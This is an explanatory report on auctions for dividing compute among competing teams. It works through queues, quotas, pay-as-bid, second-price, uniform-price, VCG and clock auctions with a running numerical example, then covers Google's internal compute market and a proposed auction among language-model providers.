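# Auctions for allocating compute among competing teams, and how AI agents can exploit them

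## What an auction for compute has to decide

A compute auction divides computers among teams that together want more of them than there are. The operator, who runs the machines, announces what is on offer. Teams submit bids, and a rule known in advance uses the bids to determine what each team gets and pays, a step that economists call clearing. The usual unit on sale is the node-hour, one machine for one hour. In AI work, the machine is normally a server full of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, such as Google's tensor-processing units (TPUs). Most auctions of computer time so far have taken payment in credits instead of money. Credits are an internal currency that buys only time on the shared machines.

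The supply of node-hours is fixed in the short run, and operators consider auctions because they do not know how much each team values the allocations it might get. A team's value for an allocation is the most it would give to have it, and only the team knows that number. The operator can see that a machine is busy, but not whether it is running a decisive experiment or a careless rerun of last week's. Asking teams does not help much, since a team that wants more machines has a strong incentive to call its work urgent.

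Take four identical blocks of GPU time and three teams. The table gives, in credits, what each further block is worth to each team.

| Team | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 5 | no use |
| C | 6 | 2 | no use |

The four highest numbers are 10, 8, 7 and 6, so the best division gives A two blocks, B one and C one, for a total value of 31. This is easy to work out from the table, but the operator cannot see the table.

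### Disputes over chips inside AI companies

Josh You's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, an allocation that wastes one percent of the spending costs about $100 million a quarter.

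In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described how Google divides compute among its teams, in a report that Hindustan Times also ran as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for the return of Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Less than two years later he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Google has a formal allocation process, but according to people familiar with the matter, its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it for projects he thinks are important. Readers can't tell from the report whether the other project deserved the chips more than Shazeer's did, and it isn't clear that Google's managers could tell either.

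Researchers respond to a process like this by working on whatever the people who hand out chips favor. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that colleagues who want more compute often pick short-term questions that might feed into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. He and several of the other people quoted have since founded companies, so they are not neutral, and Google calls its process "rigorous". Google Brain, one of two laboratories that Google merged in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to buy chips at prices that moved with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits and spent a teammate's share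 while the teammate slept or was on holiday.

A team promised a share of compute may not receive it. OpenAI announced in 2023 that a team working on the dangers of advanced AI would get 20% of its computing power over four years. According to unnamed sources cited in Quartz's *OpenAI didn't keep promises made to its AI safety team, report says*, the team never came close to that figure, and OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% in each year or 5% a year for four years. Another approach is to inspect how engineers use compute. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Musk asked SpaceX's AI engineers to justify their use of GPUs and warned that waste could mean dismissal. Such a threat may deter teams from leaving machines idle, but it does little to rank two projects that both keep their machines busy.

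### What queues, quotas and equal shares waste

A first-come, first-served queue rewards speed. Suppose each of the three teams in turn takes every block it has any use for. The four blocks then yield 21 credits of value when A comes last, 30 when B comes first and A second, and 25.5 on average over the six orders. No order yields 31, because an earlier team always takes a block that is worth more to a later one.

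Computing centres have tried to fix the queue by adding priority levels, but AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) point out in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* that the software cannot automatically stop users from inflating the priority of their own jobs. In the example, suppose the operator asks the teams for their values, believes the answers and charges nothing. If C claims 9 credits for each of two blocks, the operator gives C two blocks and the others one each. C gains 2 credits of value, A loses 7, and the total falls to 26.

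Equal shares give teams no reason to exaggerate, since nobody reports anything. Giving each team one block is worth 24 and leaves the fourth block idle. Dividing every machine's time among all users can be much worse under heavy demand. AuYoung and colleagues note that each user's slice shrinks as the number of users grows, while the overhead of switching between them stays constant or rises, until hardly anyone gets useful work done.

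People have complained about fixed quotas for about as long as they have shared computers. In *Allocation of Time-Sharing System Resources*, a memo from April 1965, Saltzer (1965) described the faults of MIT's scheme, which gave each user separate allotments for different times of day and for disk storage. A user who ran out of one allotment could not keep working and left the others unused. To keep the machine busy anyway, administrators promised more than they had and risked running out. Users had to predict their needs in each category, so they padded their estimates. Larger machines had not solved the problem some forty years later. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, an account of an older experiment at Google, Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025) report that manual quotas left shortages in some pools of machines and surpluses in others,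 because no operator could gather enough information about so many different users.

Saltzer wanted to replace the allotments with a single pot of credits and a published list of rates, cheaper at night. He conceded that users could still all spend everything on the same afternoon, and he mentioned the weeks before thesis deadlines. An administrator has to guess what rates to publish, whereas in an auction the bids set the price, and a team that wants a block in the busy week has to outbid the others who want it. Having to pay for blocks also discourages exaggeration. A second block is worth only 2 credits to C, so C would lose by falsely claiming it at any price above 2.

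Bidding is also wasteful. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, ask what four hours of processor time are worth to someone a week before a conference deadline. Few people could answer, and a team has to answer again for every combination of machines it might want. It also has to forecast its needs minutes or days ahead, and if the forecast is wrong, it loses either the block of time or the experiment. When demand is low or one project obviously matters most, a queue or a phone call takes less effort.

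### The choices inside an auction

An auction for compute has to decide what a bid can specify. In *Tycoon*, a market for computer time from 2004, a bid names a machine, a type of resource, a number of credits and a length of time, and the bidder gets roughly as much of the resource as the credits will buy. Google's experimental market let a team list several acceptable bundles of processors, memory and disk in different places, with one maximum price for any of them. A bid for a bundle that is worthless to the bidder unless complete is called a combinatorial bid. A team that needs either sixty-four machines at once or none can hardly express that without a combinatorial bid, but such bids make clearing the auction much harder computationally.

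The operator also decides who sees the bids. If bids are sealed, rivals cannot read them before the auction clears. A bid board shows all bidders the current bids or offers, which helps newcomers judge what a block costs and lets everyone else watch their competitors.

An auction can choose the set of bids with the highest total. It can also run as a clock auction, in which the auctioneer raises the price step by step and bidders say how much they still want, until demand no longer exceeds supply. Under a third rule, proportional share, each bidder gets a fraction of the resource equal to its fraction of the total money bid, so no bidder loses outright. Under any of these rules, the operator may set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.

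The auction must separately decide what winners pay. In a pay-as-bid or first-price auction, each winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, which sells a single item, the winner pays the highest losing bid. A uniform-price auction is the equivalent for multiple identical units. All winners pay the same price per unit, which in this report is also the highest losing bid. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part.

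The designer also has to choose between virtual currency and real money. Shneidman and colleagues observed that almost all deployed computing markets had used a virtual currency, and they listed its problems: heavy users run out of credits, hoarders take credits out of circulation, and each new member's starting balance adds to inflation. Real money avoids some of these problems, but researchers dislike losing a machine to a colleague with a larger grant.

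Finally, an auction has to set how long bids last and how often it clears. A Tycoon bid stays in force until the user cancels it or runs out of credits. Stokely and colleagues had roughly weekly auctions in mind, for long-term quotas rather than single jobs. Frequent clearing suits teams whose needs change by the hour, while infrequent clearing gives teams a firm allocation to plan around but requires them to know their needs earlier.

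### Four standards for the result

Economists judge such rules by a few standard tests. In the notation used here, team i receives blocks xᵢ, which are worth vᵢ(xᵢ) to the team, and pays pᵢ.

Allocative efficiency is the share of the greatest possible total value that an allocation achieves:

efficiency = Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ) ÷ max Σᵢ vᵢ(yᵢ)

where the maximum runs over every division y that the stock allows. The queue in the example averages 25.5 out of 31, or 82%, and equal shares with one idle block reach 77%. Payments do not enter, because credits that one party spends another party collects.

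Voluntary participation means that no team ends up worse off than if it had stayed away:

vᵢ(xᵢ) − pᵢ ≥ 0 for every team i

Under envy-freeness, no team would rather have another team's blocks at the other team's payment:

vᵢ(xᵢ) − pᵢ ≥ vᵢ(xⱼ) − pⱼ for every pair of teams i and j

A rule is strategyproof if no bidder can gain by misreporting its value, whatever the others do. With uᵢ for what team i keeps (value minus payment), and b₋ᵢ for the bids of all the others, this reads:

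uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every value vᵢ, every false bid bᵢ and every b₋ᵢ

Suppose the operator happens to set a flat price of 5.5 credits per block. A buys two, B one and C one, which is the efficient division. A keeps 6 credits of surplus, B 2.5 and C 0.5, so all three gain by taking part. No team would prefer another's allocation, since A would keep only 4.5 with a single block, and B and C would each do worse with two. Any price between 5 and 6 would also work. Finding such a price from the bids alone is difficult, because a team whose bid can move the price has a reason to bid something other than its value.

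An operator can easily pass three of the tests by giving up on the fourth. Giving each team one free block is voluntary, envy-free and strategyproof, but it loses almost a quarter of the value. Stokely and colleagues did not require Google's market to be strategyproof. They required that no winner pay more than its stated maximum, which makes participation voluntary, and that every loser's stated maximum be below the price of the cheapest bundle it had asked for, which comes close to envy-freeness. Both conditions rely on the maximums teams state, so they guarantee less if teams bid below what the compute is worth to them.

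Strategyproofness covers only a single bidder misreporting its value under one name. This includes demand reduction, in which a team asks for fewer units than it wants in order to lower the price of the rest. It does not cover bidding rings, whose members agree to restrain their bids against one another, or false-name bids, which a bidder enters under extra identities it controls.

Efficiency is also limited because it measures value in credits, and a team with a large budget can put a high value on everything. An efficient allocation therefore serves the company only as far as the budgets, which someone still has to set, reflect the company's priorities.

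### Sutherland's auction and why few followed it

Ivan Sutherland's "A Futures Market in Computer Time" (1968) describes an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early small computer, at Harvard. AuYoung and colleagues know of no earlier market for computing. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) reports that users received different amounts of money according to the importance of their projects, and that they learned to bid properly over time. The price moved with demand. Sutherland claimed that the auction avoided the periodic swings in use that often came with monthly schemes, a problem similar to the rush that had worried Saltzer three years earlier.

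The idea did not spread. In the early years, according to Shneidman and colleagues, pricing schemes were complicated for what they achieved, and the users of a shared computer mostly cooperated under a single owner, so researchers focused on keeping the machine busy rather than on deciding who deserved it. Market systems reappeared every few years, but none got a real field test, and their designers often had to create the competition for machines artificially.

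By 2005, they argued, the case had changed. Demand on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of machines that research groups shared, had reached many times its capacity. Operating systems could now enforce an allocation by keeping users apart. Bidding languages could express combinations and alternatives, and commercial software could solve much larger clearing problems. Most of the remaining problems were not mathematical. A community that adopts a market has to state openly what it wants to achieve, such as efficiency, support for small experiments or help for underrepresented users. Sellers have to divide up resources that are useless apart, such as memory without a processor. Buyers need help with forecasting and valuing, a currency they care about and an interface they can tolerate.

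The AI companies of 2026 fit this account only in part. Demand is pressing and the competition is real, but a company is again a single owner, with executives who can settle disputes by decree. Shneidman and colleagues assumed a setting too large for any committee to run, while a market inside a company has to keep working even though a founder can overrule it.

In an early version of their paper, Shneidman and colleagues doubted that other researchers would accept what market mechanisms imply, and called for trials "in the wild". Most of the group then ran two such trials. Bellagio auctioned machines on PlanetLab for six months, and Mirage auctioned time on a shared sensor network. AuYoung and colleagues judged the deployments mostly successful, but found that some users could manipulate the auction timetable, and that showing users more of the market made it easier to abuse as well as to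 use.

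## Sealed bids and what the winners pay

How a team should bid in a sealed-bid auction depends mostly on the payment rule. Much of the theory comes from the economist William Vickrey's 1961 article *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*.

### Pay-as-bid auctions

Suppose the operator sells a single block and the winner pays its own bid. A team that values the block at 10 credits and bids 10 gains nothing if it wins. If it bids 8 and wins, it gains 2 credits, but a rival is more likely to outbid it. Economists call bidding below one's own valuation "shading" the bid.

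In Vickrey's simplest case there are n bidders. Each knows its own value v and thinks every rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. To find the best bid, suppose every rival bids some fraction k of its value. A bid of b beats a given rival if that rival's value is below b/k, and the probability of this is also b/k (for bids up to k, the most any rival would bid). The bid beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected gain is the profit from winning times the chance of winning:

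(v − b) × (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹

It is greatest where its derivative with respect to b is zero:

(n − 1)(v − b) = b, so b = (n − 1)/n × v

The best bid does not depend on the fraction k. If all the rivals bid (n − 1)/n of their values, a bidder does best to bid the same fraction of its own. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing its own bid alone. Each bidder bids half its value when there are two bidders and nine tenths when there are ten.

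When every team shades its bid by the same fraction, the team with the highest value still bids the most, so the allocation is efficient. It can be inefficient when the bidders differ. Suppose everyone knows that a block is worth 0.8 to the first team, perhaps because its training run is on a public schedule, while the second team's value could be anything from 0 to 1. In Vickrey's solution, the first team picks its bid at random between 0.40 and 0.64, because the second team could narrowly outbid any fixed number. If the second team's value is 0.9, it bids about 0.62 and sometimes loses to the first team, which values the block less.

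Bidders also have to spend time studying their rivals. That effort is wasted to the operator, and it grows quickly with the number of units. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that equilibrium bids in multi-unit auctions are typically intractable to compute, even if all bidders start from the same beliefs.

### Second-price auctions

Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder get the item and pay the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a team can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. To see why, let v be that value and m the highest bid from anyone else. The team wins if it bids more than m, and it then pays m.

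- If m is below v, a truthful bid wins and gains v − m. Any other bid above m has the same result, and a bid below m gives up the gain.
- If m is above v, a truthful bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid below m also loses, and a bid above m wins the block for more than it is worth to the team.
- If m equals v, the team gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

The proof holds whatever the rivals' values are and whether or not their bids are sensible, so the team only has to work out what the block is worth to itself, which is itself hard.

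In Vickrey's symmetric case, the operator loses no revenue on average by charging the winner less than it bid. The highest of n values averages n/(n + 1), and a pay-as-bid winner pays (n − 1)/n of its value, so the average price is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The second-highest value, which sets the price under the second-price rule, has the same average. With three bidders, the price averages 0.5 under both rules, but its variance is three times as large under the second-price rule. If the bidders are asymmetric, either rule can bring in more revenue.

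Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid. Bidders would then bid more than their values, hoping the third-highest bid turns out to be low, and would again have to guess what their rivals will do.

### Several blocks at one price

In the earlier example, three teams compete for four blocks. A values its first, second and third blocks at 10, 7 and 4 credits, B values its first and second at 8 and 5, and C values its first and second at 6 and 2. In a uniform-price auction, each team bids separately for each additional block, and the four highest bids win.

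If all three teams bid their values, the winning bids are 10, 8, 7 and 6, and the highest losing bid, B's 5, sets the price. A pays 10 for two blocks worth 17, so it gains 7. Now suppose A uses a tactic called demand reduction, bidding 10 for one block and not bidding for a second. The winning bids become 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the price falls to C's losing bid of 2. A pays 2 for a block worth 10, so it gains 8. Total value falls from 31 to 29, because a block worth 7 to A goes to B, which values it at 5. Revenue falls from 20 to 8.

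The other teams have no reason to complain, because B's gain rises from 3 to 9 and C's from 1 to 4, both larger increases than A's. A can't get the same result by lowering its second bid slightly, because that bid would become the highest losing bid. If A bid 4 for its second block, it would lose the block and pay 4 for the first, for a gain of 6. A also needs some idea of the losing bids to know whether withdrawing its second bid would help. If C's second block were worth 4 instead of 2, withdrawing would lower the price only to 4, and A would do better to bid truthfully.

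Teams shade their bids on the later blocks. According to *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012), a bidder never does better by misreporting the value of its first unit. A team's first bid is its highest, so if that bid is the highest losing bid and so sets the price, the team has won nothing and pays nothing. A team that wants only one block should therefore bid truthfully, and in that case the uniform price works like the second-price rule. Vickrey warned that this no longer holds once a bidder wants two units. He compared such a bidder to two single-unit buyers with a "built-in collusion".

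Demand reduction can make an auction no more useful than an equal-shares rule. Suppose two teams compete for two blocks, and each team values both blocks equally, at an amount between 0 and 1 that the other can't see. If each bids its value for one block and zero for the other, each gets one block at a price of zero. If one team raised its second bid to a small amount ε, it would almost certainly pay ε more for its first block. It would win the second only if the rival's value were below ε, which has probability ε, and that block is worth at most 1 to it. The expected cost is therefore at least as large as the expected gain, and the same holds for larger second bids. Neither team has a reason to bid more for a second block, and on average the equal split yields only three quarters of the greatest possible value.

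*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 1998) describes the general pattern, in which large bidders understate their demand and sometimes lose units to smaller bidders with lower values. The published version (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that, apart from special cases, every equilibrium of the uniform-price auction is inefficient. Under pay-as-bid, a team that values all its blocks equally shades all its bids by the same amount, so among similar teams the blocks still go to those that value them most. Among dissimilar teams, either rule can be more efficient, and either can raise more revenue.

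Governments have not settled on one rule either. Ausubel and colleagues cite a survey of debt auctions in 48 countries, of which 24 used pay-as-bid, 9 used a uniform price and 9 used both. The US Treasury moved to a uniform price for all its marketable securities in 1998, after an inconclusive trial. It based the decision partly on a revenue result for auctions of a single item, which it wrongly extended to auctions of many units. Britain's electricity auctions went from a uniform price to pay-as-bid in 2000.

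People do reduce demand in practice. Among the experiments that Ausubel and colleagues review, Kagel and Levin found substantial demand reduction under uniform pricing, and in sports card auctions with more than two bidders, it shrank with competition but didn't disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders or units significantly lessens demand reduction. Having many bidders doesn't always mean strong competition, though. Treasury auctions have many participants, yet the top five typically buy nearly half of an issue. A company in which one team needs half the machines would have the same problem, even if thirty small teams also bid.

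Some auctions make the problem worse by simplifying the bids. *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (2013) notes that in many auctions each bidder submits a single price per unit and a maximum quantity. A could not use such a bid to report that its blocks are worth 10, 7 and 4. Vickrey had already objected that these bids don't give the auctioneer enough information to find the efficient allocation.

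### How VCG removes the incentive

The VCG auction removes A's reason to bid below its true values. The four highest bids still win, but each winning team pays the value the other teams lose because it took part. With truthful bids, the payments in the example are as follows.

- Without A, the other two teams would use all four blocks, worth 8 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 21. With A present they get 8 + 6 = 14, so A pays 7.
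- Without B, the others would get 10 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 27. With B they get 17 + 6 = 23, so B pays 4.
- Without C, the others would get 10 + 7 + 4 + 8 + 5 less the lowest of these, or 30. With C they get 17 + 8 = 25, so C pays 5.

The payment is easier to calculate when the blocks are identical. A team that wins two blocks pays the sum of the two highest losing bids from other teams. For A, these bids are 5 and 2, so it pays 7.

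A now gains 17 − 7 = 10. If it bids for only one block, the others get 13 + 6 = 19 instead of the 21 they would get without A, so A pays 2 and gains 8. The table compares both strategies under both rules.

| | Uniform price, A truthful | Uniform price, A bids for one | VCG, A truthful | VCG, A bids for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks to A, B, C | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| A pays | 10 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
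| A gains | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Total value | 31 | 29 | 31 | 29 |
| Revenue | 20 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The general proof is short. Under VCG, team i's gain is

vᵢ(xᵢ) + (the value the others report for their own blocks) − (the most the others could have had without i)

Team i's report has no effect on the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value of the allocation, counting i's true value and the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, the auctioneer picks the allocation that maximises this sum, so a false report can't increase it. Team A gets 17 + 14 − 21 = 10 by reporting truthfully and 10 + 19 − 21 = 8 by holding back.

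In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) present a theorem that, under weak conditions, VCG is the only sealed-bid rule that makes truthful bidding best whatever the other bidders do, always allocates efficiently and charges losers nothing. They also ask why hardly anyone uses it to sell more than one item.

### Why VCG is rarely used

Part of the answer is that auctions for bundles are harder to clear. For identical blocks, the auctioneer only has to sort the bids. If teams bid for bundles, it has to search the combinations for the best allocation, then repeat the search without each winner in turn to calculate the payments. The teams also have to value every bundle they might want. Ausubel and Milgrom don't think complexity is the whole explanation, because buyers have run other auctions for bundles, including for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

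Low revenue matters more to them. In their example, a government sells two radio licences to three companies. The first company will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. The second and third will each pay $2 billion for one licence. VCG gives the second and third one licence each and charges them nothing. The other two companies get $2 billion of value whether or not the second takes part, because the third needs only one licence. The second therefore costs them nothing and pays nothing, and the same holds for the third. If the third company had stayed away, the second would have paid $2 billion, so an extra bidder lowered the revenue from $2 billion to zero.

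The first company's all-or-nothing demand causes this problem. If it were willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, revenue would be $2 billion. Teams that need sixty-four machines or none have the same kind of demand. An operator paid in credits might not mind losing revenue, but winners who pay nothing keep their whole budgets for the next auction. All-or-nothing demand also makes VCG vulnerable to bidders who use extra identities.

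The payments can also be hard to explain. In the three-team example, B and C each win one identical block, but B pays 4 and C pays 5. C would rather have B's block at B's payment, so the result isn't envy-free. The payments differ because B's losing bid of 5 counts against C but not against B. Ausubel and Milgrom give a starker example with two items. Both bidders offer 12 for a first item and each wins one, but one pays 8 and the other pays 1.

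Large bidders tend to do well under this rule, as Vickrey pointed out, and small ones can gain by merging. If B and C bid as one team, they would still win two blocks but pay 4 credits instead of 9, because without them A could use only one more block, worth 4 to it.

VCG also depends on teams being able to bid as much as their blocks are worth. Suppose two licences are for sale, and a company with $1.2 billion to spend values one at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion. A second company will pay $0.8 billion for one licence, and a third will pay either $1.1 billion for one or nothing. With truthful bids, the first company would pay $0.8 billion in either case, which it can afford. But if its bids can't exceed its budget, it can bid only $1.2 billion for the pair. Its bid for a single licence should then be below $0.4 billion if the third company stays out and above $0.8 billion if it comes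 in. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that no bid is best in both cases. Teams that can't bid more credits than they hold would face the same problem.

### Waiting for a cheaper block

Truthful bidding is also only the best strategy when each auction is considered alone. Operators usually sell more compute later, so a team that expects the price to fall has a reason to bid less now.

Suppose the operator sells the four blocks one after another, each in its own second-price auction, and every team bids what one more block is worth to it. A wins the first block and pays 8, B wins the second and pays 7, A wins the third and pays 6, and C wins the fourth and pays 5. A has paid 14 for two blocks worth 17, so it gains 3. Now suppose A sits out the first two rounds. B wins the first block and pays 6, and C wins the second and pays 5. The highest rival bid left is B's 5, so A buys the last two blocks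 at 5 each. The allocation is the same as before, but A gains 7 instead of 3.

The other teams can wait too. Vickrey analysed the case of two identical items that a seller auctions in turn to n bidders, each of whom wants one and has a value drawn evenly from 0 to 1. In the second auction everyone should bid truthfully, since nothing follows it. In the first, raising a bid slightly matters only if the strongest rival has almost exactly the same bid. A bidder who loses in that situation will almost certainly win the second item, at the highest value among the other n − 2 bidders. All of those values are below v, and the highest averages (n − 2)/(n − 1) × v. There is no point in paying more than that for the first item, so the equilibrium bid in the first auction is

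b = (n − 2)/(n − 1) × v

With three bidders, each bids only half its value in the first round, even though the auction uses a second-price rule. With n bidders, the expected price is (n − 2)/(n + 1) in both rounds, so once all bidders lower their first-round bids this way, waiting no longer brings a lower price on average. Vickrey expected the allocation to be worse when the bidders differ, but he found the full analysis too complicated to do.

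Compute differs from his example because a block next week is not the same as a block today. A team with a Friday deadline can't wait, and its rivals may know that. Selling many blocks together gives teams less reason to wait but requires them to plan further ahead. VCG doesn't protect against waiting either if the operator runs a new auction every week and unmet needs carry over.

### A second-price auction among model providers

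*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second-price auction in which the sellers bid for a buyer. The sellers are companies that run language models and charge users for the computation behind each answer. The auction allocates users' requests among these providers, not machines among teams, and the paper assumes that each provider has the machines it needs.

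The paper tries to solve the problem that a provider can earn more by computing more, even if the answer hardly improves. In its example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and providers charge their costs plus 25%. Provider 1 can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. Provider 2 can reach 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10. Provider 1 offers the user a better deal than Provider 2 in either mode, so it picks the more expensive one and makes a profit of $0.25 instead of about $0.06. The user's value minus the cost of the computation is then $0.80, compared with $1.15 in the cheaper mode.

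In the proposed auction, each provider bids a price and a quality, measured in dollars of value to the user. A platform picks the provider whose quality exceeds its price by the most. The user pays the winner's quality minus the difference between the runner-up's quality and price. A provider's own price does not affect what it receives if it wins, so its best strategy is to choose the amount of computation that maximises quality minus cost, and to bid its cost as the price.

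In the example, provider 1 bids its cheap mode under this rule, which is worth $1.40 to the user. Provider 2's best offer is $1.00 of quality at a price of $0.50, which would leave the user $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. The user keeps $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 under the old pricing, so the provider gets the whole improvement in this case.

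Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the idea in simulated markets, using the measured accuracies of small open models on grade-school mathematics problems. They took typical token prices from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and assumed the 25% margin and a value of $0.008 per percentage point. One market had nine providers with ordinary Llama and Qwen models, which could generate several answers and submit the best-scoring one, and the other had three providers with reasoning models. These are the changes when the auction replaced payment for computation.

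| | Nine ordinary models | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | +29% | +2.8% |
| Provider profit | −28% | +200% |
| Total welfare (users and providers) | +25% | +4% |

In the market with nine providers, computation fell from 16 generated answers per question to 2, and the price fell from $0.0012 to $0.00032. In the other market, the price rose because the runner-up was a weaker competitor. The gains depend on the assumed dollar value of accuracy, and nobody has run the auction with real providers and users. The auction also needs a way to check quality, which is easier for mathematics than for open-ended requests.

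The paper cautions that the auction may be vulnerable to manipulation or collusion, because one provider's payment depends on the others' bids. In the two-provider example, Provider 2 will lose anyway, so it can raise its price from $0.50 to $0.90 at no cost. Provider 1 would then receive $1.30 instead of $0.90, and the two could share the extra $0.40.

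## Clock auctions and Google's internal market for computing

An operator can find a uniform price without collecting sealed bids by running a clock auction, in which the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the earlier example, three teams compete for four blocks. A values its blocks at 10, 7 and 4 credits, B at 8 and 5, and C at 6 and 2. Each team asks for every block that is worth more to it than the current price.

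| Price reaches | A wants | B wants | C wants | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The clock stops at 5. A pays 10 credits for two blocks, and B and C each pay 5 for one, as they would with truthful sealed bids. The operator learns less about the winners than it would from those bids, because A never has to reveal that its first block is worth 10.

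### Knowing when to drop out

With a single block for sale, a clock auction works like a second-price auction. The price rises until only one team is left, so the winner pays roughly what the block is worth to the last team to quit. Each team does best to stay in until the price reaches its own value for the block. In laboratory experiments, people bid their own value much more often with a clock than with sealed bids. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation.

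A team that values the block at 10 credits can decide when to quit without thinking about its rivals. If it quits when the clock is at 6, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to quit at 10, at worst it still gets nothing. Once the price is above 10, the best result it can get by staying is to leave later without winning, so it loses nothing by quitting now.

Now suppose the same team has to choose between sealed bids of 10 and 11. A bid of 11 might win the block for 3, while a bid of 10 might lose. A team that looks only at the range of possible results could easily prefer 11. To see why that is a mistake, it has to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid. Whenever 11 wins at a price of 3, so does 10. Li calls this contingent reasoning, and experiments show that people find it difficult.

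Li's definition turns the difference into a test. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every point where the two first call for different actions,

best possible outcome under S′ ≤ worst possible outcome under S

An auction is obviously strategyproof if every bidder has an obviously dominant strategy. A clock auction for a single block meets this standard, but a sealed second-price auction is only strategyproof. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a bidder incapable of contingent reasoning can still recognise it as best. If each bidder can check only its own exchanges with the auctioneer, the only rules the auctioneer can credibly promise are those based on obviously dominant strategies.

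In Li's experiment, subjects played three pairs of games. The two games in each pair should have produced the same result, but only one was obviously strategyproof. Subjects chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in that one, in all three pairs, and the gap remained after five rounds with feedback. But bidders in a clock auction, unlike those in a sealed-bid auction, also watch the price climb and see others leave, so the comparison can't isolate how much of the improvement comes from obviousness.

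### Several blocks on the clock

Li's results cover cases in which each bidder either gets the item or doesn't. If every team wants at most one block, the operator can sell any number of identical blocks in a clock auction, and staying in until the price reaches the block's value to the team is still obviously right, but this stops being true when a team wants two blocks.

In the example, A can end the auction early by reducing its demand, as in the sealed auction. When the price reaches 2, total demand is 6 blocks. If A cuts its request from three blocks to one, demand falls to 4 and the clock stops. A gains 8 credits instead of 7.

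A clock auction may even make it easier for A to gain by asking for fewer blocks. A sealed bidder has to guess the losing bids, but if the auctioneer announces total demand, A can see that giving up two blocks will end the auction. A still has to guess how high the price would go if it kept bidding for more. If A asks for two blocks instead of one, the clock runs until a rival gives up a block, and at a stopping price of p, A gains 17 − 2p. That is more than the 8 it gains by asking for one block only if p is below 4.5. B holds on until 5, so A would gain less by asking for two. The operator can hide total demand to make the calculation harder, but then the teams also learn less about what blocks are worth to others.

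No redesign of the clock will fully solve this. According to Ron's *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Bade and Gonczarowski proved that no obviously strategyproof auction of several items is always efficient, even if every bundle is worth exactly the sum of its parts. An operator can always sell everything as one lot on a clock, which is obviously strategyproof. But with m items and n bidders, this guarantees only the best possible total value divided by m or n, whichever is smaller. In the example, A would buy all four blocks for 13 credits, for a total value of 21 out of a possible 31.

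### What Google's teams bid for

Google was running auctions among its own teams by 2009. *Google: Master of the Auction* (2009), a blog post, repeats an account that Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, gave Wired. Moving a product to a new data center is disruptive, so engineers put it off. Varian suggested copying airlines, which offer bigger and bigger vouchers until enough passengers give up their seats. Google would offer extra machines to groups that moved. One group might accept 50, another 100, and a third only 300.

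A rising offer gives bidders different incentives from a rising price. If the first group to accept gets the offer on the table, the auction is pay-as-bid, and the group that would move for 50 machines does better to hold out for almost 100. Google could instead start at 400 and lower the offer until one group was left. That group would get 100 machines, and it would obviously be right to stay in until the offer fell to 50.

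Google's larger experiment was a market that Stokely and colleagues presented at a computing conference in 2009 and posted online in 2025. They thank Varian for early advice on the design. Teams received "budget dollars" and could buy, sell or swap quotas with one another or the company. A quota was a long-term right to use a certain amount of processing, memory or disk in a certain cluster of machines. A separate scheduler still decided when each job ran.

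A team could list several bundles and the most it would pay for any one of them, offer quota for sale at a minimum price, or combine buying and selling in one request. Few engineers think in units of memory, so the website let them ask for services such as storage in Google's file system. It converted these requests into processors, memory and disk, and displayed the current prices before the team entered its price limit.

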